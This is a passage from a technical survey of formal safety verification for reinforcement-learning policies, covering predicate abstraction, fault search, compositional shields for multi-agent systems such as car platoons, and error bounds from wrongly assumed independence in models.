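No method is likely to avoid this difficulty in every case. Liberatore proves that it is PP-complete to decide whether a compactly written policy earns more than a given expected reward in a compactly written MDP, over a number of steps at most polynomial in the size of the description. PP is a class of problems, and a typical one is deciding whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. PP contains NP, since counting satisfying assignments is at least as hard as finding one.

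In the proof, the agent goes through n variables in order, and the model sets each one by a fair coin toss. The final reward is 1 if the values satisfy a chosen formula and 0 otherwise. If m assignments satisfy the formula, the expected reward is m/2ⁿ, so evaluating the policy is enough to count them. The coin tosses are independent and the policy makes no decisions, so all the difficulty comes from the reward, which depends on every variable together, as the ring's safety property does. Replacing a neural network with a readable policy therefore doesn't remove this worst case.

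Policies that can loop indefinitely are even harder to check. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that evaluating looping plans is PSPACE-complete, while evaluating loop-free plans is PP-complete.

These results concern exact answers, but an engineer who accepts a bound with stated confidence can simulate the model instead. If 299 independent runs contain no failure, the failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a policy that failed 1% of the time would get through 299 runs less than 5% of the time. The number of runs needed depends on how rare failures must be, not on the number of variables or the size of the network. A limit of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Simulation needs a probability for every outcome, so it can't directly cover a model that lists some outcomes as possible without giving their probabilities.

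### Grouping states by predicates

When there are too many states to list and a statistical bound isn't enough, a verifier can group states into regions and prove properties of those regions. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) introduced one such method, policy predicate abstraction, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state variables, such as x + y ≤ 1. All states that satisfy the same predicates from a chosen list form one abstract state. The method needs explicit state variables because the predicates are conditions on them.

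A small example shows how the check works. A tank has a whole-number level x from 0 to 100. At each time step a network either fills it by 5 or drains it by 5, and levels of 95 or more are unsafe. The network fills below 60 and drains from 60 to 92, but by a quirk of training it also fills at 93 and 94. The tank starts at 80 or lower.

The verifier begins with the single predicate x ≥ 95, which gives one region below 95 and one unsafe region. To find out whether the policy can move from region A to region B by a certain action, it asks a solver whether there is a state s that meets these conditions:

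s is in A, the action is possible in s, its result is in B, and the network chooses that action in s

The solver finds a possible move from below 95 to the unsafe region, because the network fills at 93. This gives an abstract path from the start to failure, but the path may be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it. This can happen because a run may enter a region at one state while the solver's example of leaving that region starts from another.

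The verifier checks the environment before the network. One fill can't raise any start level to 95, since 80 + 5 = 85, so the environment alone rules the path out. The verifier then adds the condition that would have to hold just before the failure, x ≥ 90. Next, it checks whether the network fills at any level from 85 to 89, which would take the tank from the lowest region into the middle one. It doesn't, so the tank can never leave the lowest region, which proves the policy safe despite its mistake at 93.

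Suppose the tank's level may start as high as 90. One fill would then take it to 95, so the environment allows the path. But the network drains at 90, so this time the policy rules the path out. The verifier adds a predicate, such as x < 93, that separates the real state, 90, from the solver's example, 93. The network doesn't fill at levels from 88 to 92, so the level stays below 93 and the proof succeeds.

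If a path is real, the verifier has found an actual failure. Otherwise it adds predicates and starts again. Each round separates at least two states that were previously grouped together, and there are finitely many states, so the process must end by finding a proof or a failure. In the worst case it ends only after separating all the states, which is no better than enumeration.

### Results on planning puzzles

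In the 2022 version, people chose the predicates. Choosing too few made the regions large, so the solver's checks on the network took a lot of computation, while choosing too many produced more regions than could be managed. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice a year later in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, using the refinement steps above. They tested 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, on stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages. If an action could fail by chance, they treated failure as always possible, so they counted a policy as safe only if no sequence of outcomes could lead to an unsafe state.

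Within 12 hours per network, the method proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. nuXmv, a general model checker given the networks as constraints, proved none of the policies safe. It did find failures faster in three of the six unsafe cases.

One reason for the difference is that each query in the abstraction method concerns a single decision, so the solver handles one copy of the network at a time. Searching for a failing ten-step path all at once takes ten copies. The size of the network still matters much more than it does for enumeration. With the same model of a four-block problem, the proof took 370 seconds for layers of 16 neurons and nearly seven hours for layers of 64.

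The 2026 version computes failure probabilities. A single path is usually too unlikely to exceed the limit, so a counterexample is a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds it. As before, the environment or the policy can rule out a path in the set. But a set can be spurious even when every path in it is real. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and two failing paths each have probability 0.2. If the paths exist only from different start states, they add only 0.2 to the failure probability of each start state, not 0.4. Either the environment or the policy can restrict the paths to different start states. Adding predicates that separate those states fixes the problem.

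As the tool runs, it tightens two bounds. Failing paths that it has confirmed give a lower bound on the worst failure probability from any start state, and the abstraction gives an upper bound. These are some of the results of Vinzent and colleagues for policies trained without regard to the cost of moves:

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Bounds on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
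| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 16 | 0.95 to 1 | 79 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| Package delivery | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | over the limit |

The tool finished on 16 of 32 policies within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. On several others the bounds remained too wide to be useful, as in the last row. In eight cases it had to collect more than 10,000 paths for one counterexample. It had more trouble with policies that use a filter to remove impossible actions, running out of time or memory on 9 of 13.

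The lowest upper bound in the full results is 0.19. Vinzent and colleagues deliberately made chance events dangerous to test the method, so this is weak evidence about neural policies in general. The experiments also don't show how well the method works near a limit such as 1%, where the tool would have to rule out very many unlikely paths.

Five standard probabilistic model checkers did far worse on the same policies. Storm solved one problem, with six blocks and 16 neurons per layer, in 180 seconds, more than twice as long as the new tool took. No other run finished. However, all five had to compute the network's output inside the model, neuron by neuron. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, which calls the network from outside. Enumeration would still have struggled, because the full state spaces are too large to list, according to Vinzent and colleagues.

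### Policies that choose at random

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses a different abstraction for networks that output a probability for each action. Its environments have continuous variables and respond deterministically to each action. The verifier groups states into flat-sided regions and uses an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest probability the network gives each action within a region.

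The result is an MDP whose transitions have intervals instead of single probabilities. The verifier then computes the worst case over those intervals, much as robust value iteration did for uncertainty sets, except that the intervals here allow for differences between the states in a region rather than for limited data. This gives an upper bound on the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps. If the intervals are too wide for a useful bound, the verifier splits the regions and tries again.

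### Finding the decision at fault

An engineer who learns that a policy fails also needs to know which decision to correct. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) call a state safe if some policy, not necessarily the trained one, can avoid failure from there whatever happens. A fault is a decision by the trained policy that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

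Suppose a truck is 7 units from the end of a road at speed 3. At each step it can change its speed by 1, and then it moves a distance equal to its speed. If it brakes at once, it travels 2 + 1 = 3 more units and stops in time. If it accelerates to 4, it ends that step 3 units from the end of the road and needs another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units to stop. Accelerating is the fault, although the truck doesn't pass the end until two steps later.

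The search starts by simulating the policy. When an action has several possible outcomes, the simulator favours those that seem closer to failure, which finds many more failing runs than choosing at random. A planner then works backwards along each failing run and checks whether any policy could still have avoided failure from each state. This requires a model that can simulate any action from any state, which a written factored model provides. The search uses the policy network only to produce the failing runs, so the network's size has little effect on the amount of computation.

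Jain and colleagues' preferred planner, TarjanSafe, tries actions one after another until it finds a set of choices that can continue indefinitely without failure, often by repeating a short cycle. It decided most states in a fraction of a second and found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, almost always exactly one. They also tested whether changing a single decision along any run would restore safety. For a considerable share of the states it didn't, so correcting one decision may not repair the policy.

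Schmalz and Jain later showed that TarjanSafe can take exponential time in the number of states, because it may re-examine the same states along every path. Their example has only 62 states (a start, an end and 30 layers of two states each) but over a billion paths. Their replacement, iPI, starts with a candidate policy, marks a state as unsafe when all its actions can lead to states already marked, and changes the policy to try to avoid the marked states. It repeats this until the policy avoids them or the starting state is marked. Its worst-case time is polynomial in the number of states, and it was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier problems. It decided almost all test states within a second, on models with up to 80 variables.

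Finding some safe policy can thus be much quicker than verifying a particular network, which took hours on problems with a few blocks. But the planner's proof covers only its own choices, so the trained policy may still fail in a state that the planner shows is safe. Simulated runs prove even less when none of them fails. Jain and colleagues found no failing run in the block-stacking problems, which is encouraging but doesn't rule one out. Enumeration and predicate abstraction can prove the trained policy safe in the model, while fault search can only show where it fails.

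The definition of a fault also requires that failure be avoidable with certainty, which is impossible in many systems. Any state of the ring can lead to four failures in one step, so no state is safe and no decision is a fault. The blood bank has the same problem, because its store holds 30 units and receives no new orders over the weekend, while two days of maximum demand would use 40. For such systems, an engineer could instead look for decisions that raise the lowest achievable probability of failure. Gross did something similar for the taxi by having Storm list the optimal actions in every state. This requires solving the full model, however, and the largest model in that study had 16,496 states.

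## Splitting one large check into local checks

The checks described so far treat the policy and the model as one object, so the work grows with the size of the whole system. If each part of a system depends on only a few others, an engineer may be able to prove a small property of each part and combine the proofs. Most research on this approach studies several agents that each control one part, and the proofs usually cover the safety of a filter around the agents rather than of their trained networks.

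### Shields

Such a filter, called a shield, allows only actions after which the agent can still stay safe. To compute one, a program starts with every state that satisfies the safety property. It removes each state in which every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all stay in the set. Any policy restricted by the shield is then safe in the model, so nobody has to verify the network.

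The calculation covers only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Like the search for faults in the previous section, it can't help with the ring, which has no safe states. It suits systems where careful control can rule out failure.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) study a platoon of cars in a single lane. Each second, every car brakes, coasts or accelerates, changing its speed by −2, 0 or 2 m/s. Speeds range from −10 m/s (reversing) to 20 m/s. Every gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. An agent controls each car except the front one, which changes speed at random.

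Suppose a car and the car in front of it both drive at 10 m/s. If acceleration is constant within each second, the follower's shield works out like this:

| Action | Gap must be above (m) | Gap must be below (m) |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 0 | 178 |
| coast | 20 | 190 |
| accelerate | 42 | 200 |

The 20-metre limit comes from the worst case after coasting. If the car in front brakes during the second in which the follower coasts, the gap shrinks by 1 metre. The follower then brakes too, but the car in front may keep braking until it is reversing at full speed. The gap shrinks by 2 metres in each of the next nine seconds, and by a last metre before the follower is also reversing at full speed. The shield forbids coasting at 20 metres even when the car in front is the random one, which has about a 1 in 187,000 chance of braking ten times in a row from 10 m/s.

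With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, this shield covers about 51,000 combinations of two speeds and a gap. A joint shield for three cars covers 162 million combinations, and one for ten cars covers more than 10³².

### Relying on the car behind

The rear car's shield can be computed from its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The other cars have no such local shield, because a shield has to allow for every possible outcome and another car can hit them from behind. In the model, a collision stops both cars permanently, and a stopped car can't get away if the car in front reverses into it. Brorholt and colleagues note that letting a car also observe the gap behind it doesn't help.

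Assume-guarantee reasoning gets around this by letting the proof for one part rely on promises made by others. Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if A holds, component C guarantees G". The standard rule for n components running together is:

from ⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩
conclude ⟨true⟩ C₁ ‖ C₂ ‖ … ‖ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

Each premise concerns a single component, and φ is the property of the whole system.

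The platoon's cars are numbered from the back. Car 1 has nothing behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap to car 2 without assuming anything. When the program computes car 2's shield, it leaves out every transition in which car 1 hits car 2, and the calculation now succeeds. Car 3 can then rely on car 2 in the same way, and so on up to the front.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the combined shields keep the whole platoon safe. Car 2's shield has to work against everything car 1 could do without violating its guarantee. Car 1's shield allows only some or all of that behaviour, and removing behaviour can't create a new way to fail. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because the designer has already decided which car is responsible for each gap.

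In this method, people have to supply the promises, and the paper calls finding them "an art". The choice is easy for the platoon, since each car promises its own share of the overall property. Other systems need promises that don't appear in the overall property.

### What the split saved and what it cost

Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a joint shield for three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds. All the cars have the same kind of view and the same duty, so one calculation was enough for the nine agents in a ten-car platoon.

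They then trained the agents one at a time, starting with the car behind the leader. The shields rule out collisions from behind, so what the cars further back learn later can't change the conditions in which a car was trained. Each agent was trained to minimize the sum of its gaps to the car in front over 100 seconds.

For comparison, they trained one controller for all the cars, with the same shields. They also trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, and penalised each unsafe step. The table gives the lowest costs for the cars and for a chemical plant.

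| Method | Shields | Platoon | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained one at a time | local | 26,435 | 172 |
| One controller for everything | local | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| MAPPO | none | 16,854 | 291 |

Choosing at random among the actions the shields allow gave a cost of 71,871 on the platoon, so the single controller had learned almost nothing. The researchers suggest that it had too many states and actions to handle.

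The best unshielded policy beat the shielded agents by driving very close, at the risk of a crash. Its cost corresponds to an average gap of at most 19 metres, compared with about 29 for the shielded agents. Other MAPPO runs often had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties for unsafe driving, and a significant number of violations remained after training.

Part of the ten-metre difference presumably comes from guarding against events as unlikely as ten brakes in a row. But the shielded agents may also have chosen poorly among the actions their shields allowed, because each one minimised only its own gap. Brorholt and colleagues prove that, if each agent finds a unique optimum, no agent's policy can change without making the result worse for at least one of them, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest total gap.

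The chemical plant has ten production units with storage tanks. The units feed each other and two consumers. Agents open and close the inflows to their own tanks but can't stop other units or consumers from drawing on them. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, may not run empty. Unit 9 can't guarantee alone that it won't run empty, because its outside supplier can't cover the highest possible demand.

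The overall property allows the other eight tanks to run empty, so Brorholt and colleagues added a requirement that none of them do. Units 1 to 3 can meet it without depending on other units, units 4 and 5 depend on those three, and so on down to units 9 and 10. Computing the local shields took less than a second, while computing a joint shield was infeasible. The shielded agents also had the lowest cost here, so a shield doesn't always make the result worse. It can help an agent learn by leaving fewer actions to explore.

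### What independent permissions rule out

When agents choose without communicating, every combination of their individually allowed actions has to be safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how this requirement can rule out safe joint actions, using an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0, which leaves only one of the three safe joint actions. If the team earns most from (1, 0), the shields have removed the best safe choice.

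Agreeing in advance recovers some of this. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose either value, so (0, 0) and (1, 0) are both allowed. No set of independent permissions can keep all three safe pairs, because allowing each agent to choose 1 would also allow (1, 1).

The loss grows with the number of agents. Suppose each of the ten machines in the ring had its own agent deciding whether to reboot it, with at most one reboot allowed per step. The agents would have eleven valid joint choices, since they could reboot any one machine or none. But if they choose independently, only one agent can be permitted to reboot its machine in a given step, which leaves only two of the eleven choices. The fixed turns in the section on policy forms work this way, and they left a failed machine waiting up to nine steps for its reboot.

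*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) describes an earlier method that starts from a joint shield and picks one safe joint action for each situation. It then adds actions to each agent's permissions as long as every combination remains safe. In the two-agent example, starting from (0, 0), this keeps two of the three safe pairs. The paper reports that agents with local shields perform about as well as agents with the joint one. However, the method still requires computing the joint shield first, so it removes the need for communication but does not make the original calculation smaller.

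Agents that see different parts of the state have less shared information to coordinate with. Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, describe a version in which a logic solver searches for permissions for each agent that depend only on that agent's own observations. The agents' protocol has to be fixed in advance. Letting agents remember a limited history makes more problems solvable, but the search takes longer.

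Splitting the safety requirement can help even with a single agent. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build a shield from separate parts of the safety requirement for an agent with limited sensors. They report that this kept the agent safe in environments a hundred times larger than other leading model-based methods could handle.

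### Promises that rely on each other

The rule for the platoon needs an order in which no guarantee relies on a later one. Without that order, a proof can reach a false conclusion. Suppose two programs repeatedly copy each other's number. Each guarantees that its number will be even if the other's is, and both guarantees are true. Using each guarantee to justify the other would seem to prove that both numbers are always even, but if both start odd, they stay odd. The argument becomes valid if both numbers start even, because each step then relies only on the step before.

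Adalat and colleagues use this step-by-step reasoning to certify obligations that depend on each other. Their contract gives each agent an obligation in temporal logic, and together the obligations must imply the global safety property. A program pairs each obligation with a monitor that records whether the agent has broken it, and combines the monitors with a finite model of the environment.

The program then computes a shield for all the agents at once. It keeps a combined state if no obligation is broken there and it can give every agent at least one permitted action, such that every combination of the agents' permitted actions leads only to kept states. It removes the other states and repeats the check until nothing changes. If the initial state remains, the contract is certified, because permitted actions always lead to another remaining state and every obligation therefore holds at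 every step. Each agent must also be able to work out its permitted actions from its own observations.

One of the test environments has a runner that needs to pass through two doors. Each door stays open only while another agent stands on its pressure plate, and the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. If the other two agents might leave their plates at any time, the runner can't safely enter a doorway. The certified contract commits each of them to staying on its plate until someone reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

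During training, a selection algorithm tries different certified contracts and increasingly uses those that bring the team more reward. It switches only between episodes, so the agents are safe throughout training. The search for contracts gave these results in the six environments:

| Environment | Contracts tried | Contracts certified | Do independent shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
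| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Foraging | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Routing paths on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Doors and pressure plates | 2 | 1 | no |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | no |

Where independent shields exist, the contracts yielded more reward than those shields and nearly as much as a central controller restricted by a joint shield. In the other three environments, certified contracts could guarantee the chosen property, which no set of independent permissions could do. The evidence comes from three runs per setting.

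However, the certification calculation covers the whole environment and all the monitors together, so only the finished permissions are local. The test environments are correspondingly small, with two learning agents in five of them and three in the other. The car platoon comes from Brorholt and colleagues but has three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 m/s and gaps of up to 20 metres, whereas the ordered rule handled ten cars with gaps of up to 200 metres. Adalat and colleagues report hardly any extra training time, but that excludes the time spent building the contract library.

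### Splitting by place

An engineer can also give each region of the environment its own check. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) does this for agents moving around grids, with one shield for each small block of cells. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join another, and it stays where it is unless both accept. Each shield has to allow for the other refusing, so it can't give the agent's cell to another agent too early.

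On four maps with two agents, both a joint shield and the regional shields prevented every collision. The regional shields added 0.3 to 2.1 steps per episode, partly because of delays at borders. With more than two agents on these maps, the researchers couldn't compute a joint shield. In two other environments with four agents, unshielded learners had about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes, and learners with regional shields had none. The researchers drew the regions by hand. The method also needs the shields to communicate while the agents move, and Brorholt and colleagues point out that it saves little when many agents interact in the same place.

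*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) also splits the check by place, but for a single agent, and it splits the policy too. People supply a map of the rooms and the doors between them. The dynamics inside each room are unknown, but a simulator is available. For each room and exit, the agent learns a policy for reaching that exit while avoiding moving obstacles. It also learns a small latent model of the room, and a program can compute the policy's chance of success in that model.

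A planner then chooses an exit each time the agent enters a room. The choice has to depend on which door the agent came in by, because a policy that is safe from one door may hit an obstacle from another. The planner solves an MDP with one state for each way of entering a room, plus a failure state, and each transition probability is a room policy's discounted chance of success. The size of this MDP depends on the map, not on how large the rooms are. The chances multiply along a route, so four rooms with success chances of 0.95 each give about 0.81 before discounting.

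The planner's estimate is only as good as the room models. The room error is the average total variation distance between the next latent state that the model predicts and the one the simulator produces. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the estimated and true discounted success probabilities of the whole controller differ by at most

(entrance error + κ × average room error / c) / (r(1 − γ))

The entrance error measures how badly the models predict the state in which the agent enters a room. The number c is the lowest chance, over rooms and exits, that a step neither leaves the room nor ends the run, and r is the share of steps at which a run resets. The factor κ accounts for the fact that the planner may send the agent into a room in different states from those it started in during training. It is the largest ratio between the two entry probabilities, raised to the power of the number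 of states. With 1,000 states, a 1% mismatch can make κ about 21,000.

The measured room errors were between 0.48 and 0.78. If the entry states match perfectly, there is no entrance error, runs last 100 steps on average, and γ = 0.99, a room error of 0.48 still gives a bound of at least 4,800. That bound is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The measurement exaggerates the error because it counts unpredictability as a mistake, so even a perfect model of a fair coin would score 0.5. But getting a usable bound from this formula would still require far smaller errors than those measured.

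The experiments used rooms of 20 by 20 cells. A standard learner trained on the whole building failed to reach the target, while the planner succeeded fairly often on all but the largest map:

| Rooms | Lives | Moving obstacles | Runs that reached the target | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
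| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The last two columns are discounted, so slow successes count for little. In every row but the first, the prediction was more than twenty times the observed value. Part of the mismatch may be because the obstacles move between rooms, so what the agent meets on entering a room can depend on more than the door it used. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, adds a test with visual input from the game Doom and reports predictions close to the observed values.

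Dividing the building into rooms had a clearer advantage in reuse. The same four policies, one for each direction, served all nine rooms, whereas a separate policy for each room's four exits would have meant 36. An engineer who changes the map only has to rerun the planner, as long as the new rooms resemble the old ones.

### Certificates for continuous systems

Shields need a finite set of states, so the cars' speeds and the gaps between them had to be rounded. For continuous systems, a verifier can use a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions that imply safety. Suppose the number is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the agent reaches its target. Its expected value then never rises above 1, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target is at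 most 1 in 20.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a policy for each part of a longer task, along with a neural network that serves as the certificate for that part. If a task has two parts that each succeed with probability at least 0.95, and the second is allowed to start from any state where the first can end, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.9025. Delgrange and colleagues note that this method needs the transition probabilities in advance, while theirs needs only a simulator.

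These certificates cover a single system that performs tasks in sequence. In a network, the parts run at the same time and affect each other, so the value of one part's certificate may rise because of its neighbours. Control engineers handle this with small-gain conditions. Suppose two parts each have a certificate whose next value is at most 0.5 times its current value plus 0.3 times its neighbour's. These weights add up to 0.8, so the larger of the two values shrinks by at least a fifth per step, which proves both parts stable. If the neighbour's weight is 0.6, the total is 1.1 and the proof fails. The ring without reboots fails a similar test, because the influences of a machine's own condition and its predecessor's add up to 1.38.

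Neural networks can supply the certificates for such a proof, but training them isn't enough. Brorholt and colleagues point out that an existing method, which trains many agents with a loss function that encodes a safety certificate, encourages safety without guaranteeing it. A verifier still has to show that the conditions hold in every state, including those that never came up in training.

### Where splitting fails

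Splitting saves little when each part depends on many others. If a car's safety depended directly on the two cars in front of it, its local shield would have to cover three speeds and two gaps. That is the 162-million-state problem for which the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. The platoon splits well because each car's safety depends directly on only one other car, however long the platoon is.

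The property has to split too. The platoon's property is already a list of conditions on separate gaps, but the ring's limit of three failures is a count over all ten machines. An engineer could divide the ring into two halves and allow one failure in the first and two in the second. If all the machines are working and nobody reboots any, the chance that four or more are down at the next step is 0.10%. The chances that the halves exceed their limits add up to 2.4%, about 23 times as much. Most of that 2.4% comes from cases within the ring's limit of three, such as two failures in the first half and none in the second.

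The ordered rule needs a starting point, which a loop doesn't have. On a circular road, every car has another behind it, so no car's guarantee can come first. An engineer could still start from safe gaps and argue, second by second, that each car avoids the one in front as long as it has not itself been hit. The calculation of Adalat and colleagues can certify such a loop, but it needs the joint model of all the cars, which the split was meant to avoid.

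Finally, a local check can rely on a guarantee about another part only if that part can meet it. If a person drives one of the cars, that car has no shield, so there is no guarantee that it won't hit the car in front. A part may also fail to meet its guarantee because of a dependence missing from the model.

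## When the assumed structure is wrong

A missing dependence can leave a proof correct and its conclusion about the real system false. Two machines are enough for an example. Each fails with probability 0.01 per step, an engineer repairs any failed machine at once, and the service they provide stays up as long as either of them works. A modeller who assumes that the machines fail independently writes this in PRISM:

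```
module machine1
  m1 : [0..1] init 1;
  [step] true -> 0.99:(m1'=1) + 0.01:(m1'=0);
endmodule

module machine2 = machine1 [ m1=m2 ] endmodule

P<=0.1 [ F<=1000 (m1=0 & m2=0) ]
```

The last line requires that the chance of an outage within 1,000 steps be at most 10%. In the model, both machines fail in the same step with probability 0.0001, so the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and the model satisfies the property.

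Now suppose that the machines share a power supply, which cuts out with probability 0.002 per step and takes both of them down. These cuts are part of the same 1% failure rate. Each machine's probability q of failing for its own reasons then satisfies 0.002 + 0.998q = 0.01, so q is about 0.0080. The outcomes of a single step are:

| Outcome | Independent failures | Shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
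| Both fail | 0.00010 | 0.00206 |
| Only machine 1 fails | 0.00990 | 0.00794 |
| Only machine 2 fails | 0.00990 | 0.00794 |
| Neither fails | 0.98010 | 0.98206 |

Outages are now about 21 times as frequent, and the chance of one within 1,000 steps is 87%.

The first two rows add up to 0.01 in both columns, so an engineer who estimates one table per machine gets a perfect fit either way. Uncertainty sets don't help much. If each machine failed 50 times in a log of 5,000 steps, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 1.3%, and the worst case over both intervals is a 16% chance of an outage, when the true chance is 87%. At 99.99% confidence, the worst case is 24%. A longer log makes the error larger because the intervals shrink, and with 500,000 steps the worst case falls to 10%.

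The engineer can find the error by counting joint failures in the same log, as in the earlier test for a shared shock. In 5,000 steps, the expected number of joint failures is 0.5 if failures are independent and 10.3 with the shared supply.

Average performance doesn't reveal the mistake either. The expected number of working machines is 1.98 in both models, because the expectation of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are correlated. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) studies more generally when the value of a two-agent system can be split into one function per agent. The split is exact if the system's transitions are separable in the paper's sense, and otherwise the distance to the nearest separable system bounds the error. But a planner can predict its reward accurately with a model that is badly wrong about outages, because an outage involves both machines at once.

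### Failures that come in bursts

Shared causes of failure are common in real data centres. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* followed tens of Google's storage clusters over a year. It grouped failures that happened almost simultaneously and found that a large fraction of all failures came in bursts. Most of the large bursts were associated with events that affected one or more whole racks of machines. The paper concluded that an availability model depends critically on how well it accounts for the frequency and size of correlated failures.

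If a model assumes that servers fail independently, bursts of simultaneous failures are practically impossible in that model. For a rack of 20 servers that each fail with probability 0.01 per step, the chance that ten or more fail in the same step would be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. In a real rack, one faulty switch or power unit can make such bursts routine.

Alibaba's data centres have the same problem with solid-state drives. *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* (2021) uses trouble tickets and the physical location of each drive for nearly one million drives of 11 models. Correlated failures within the same server or rack were common.

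The model of the ring assumes independence by default. Both studies are good evidence against doing so, though neither concerns a learned planner or a formal proof that turned out to be false.

### How small errors add up

General bounds show how much a wrong structure can change an answer. Let d be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's and the real system's next-state distributions. For the two machines, d is 0.0039.

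Imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same state, under the same policy. It is possible to link their random draws so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − d. The chance that they stay together for H steps is then at least (1 − d)ᴴ, and as long as they do, any event happens in both or in neither. So the two probabilities of an event within H steps differ by at most

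1 − (1 − d)ᴴ

For discounted reward, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most

γd / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong next state can mean losing all future reward, and the other because the model can be wrong again at every step. A planner that optimises in the wrong model may lose up to twice this amount compared with the best policy, since the value computed in the model may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

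Both bounds soon become useless:

| Error per step, d | Event, 10 steps | Event, 200 steps | Event, 1,000 steps | Value, γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) | Value, γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.181 | 0.632 | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| 0.00393 (two machines) | 0.039 | 0.545 | 0.980 | 0.35 | 38.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.9 | 99 |
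| 0.05 | 0.401 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.5 | 495 |

The last entry allows an error of 495 in a value that can't exceed 100. Adding up the chance that the two systems have separated by each step gives a tighter bound, γd / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d))), which never exceeds the maximum value. In the last row, it still allows an error of 83, which is too large for the bound to be much use.

For the two machines over 1,000 steps, the event bound is 0.98 and the actual error is 0.78, so the bound is not especially loose. The engineer can tighten it a little by ignoring differences that don't matter. If the engineer only distinguishes steps with an outage from steps without one, d falls to 0.0020 and the bound falls to 0.86.

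These bounds are hard to meet by testing. To keep the structural error below 1% over 200 steps, as the ring's safety property would require, d has to be below about 0.00005. If the only error is a shared cause affecting one pair of machines, a d of 0.00005 adds 0.000025 to the pair's joint failure probability of 0.0025. Detecting that increase with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 31 million steps in which both machines and their predecessors are working. A test on a realistic log can rule out large structural errors, but it can't make this bound small enough for the ring.

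### Wrong structure as a deliberate choice

People sometimes leave out a dependence on purpose because a smaller model needs less data. Lu and colleagues, whose sampling method came up earlier, analyse this choice. They take a system that doesn't factor exactly, approximate it by a product of small tables, and split the resulting error into two parts:

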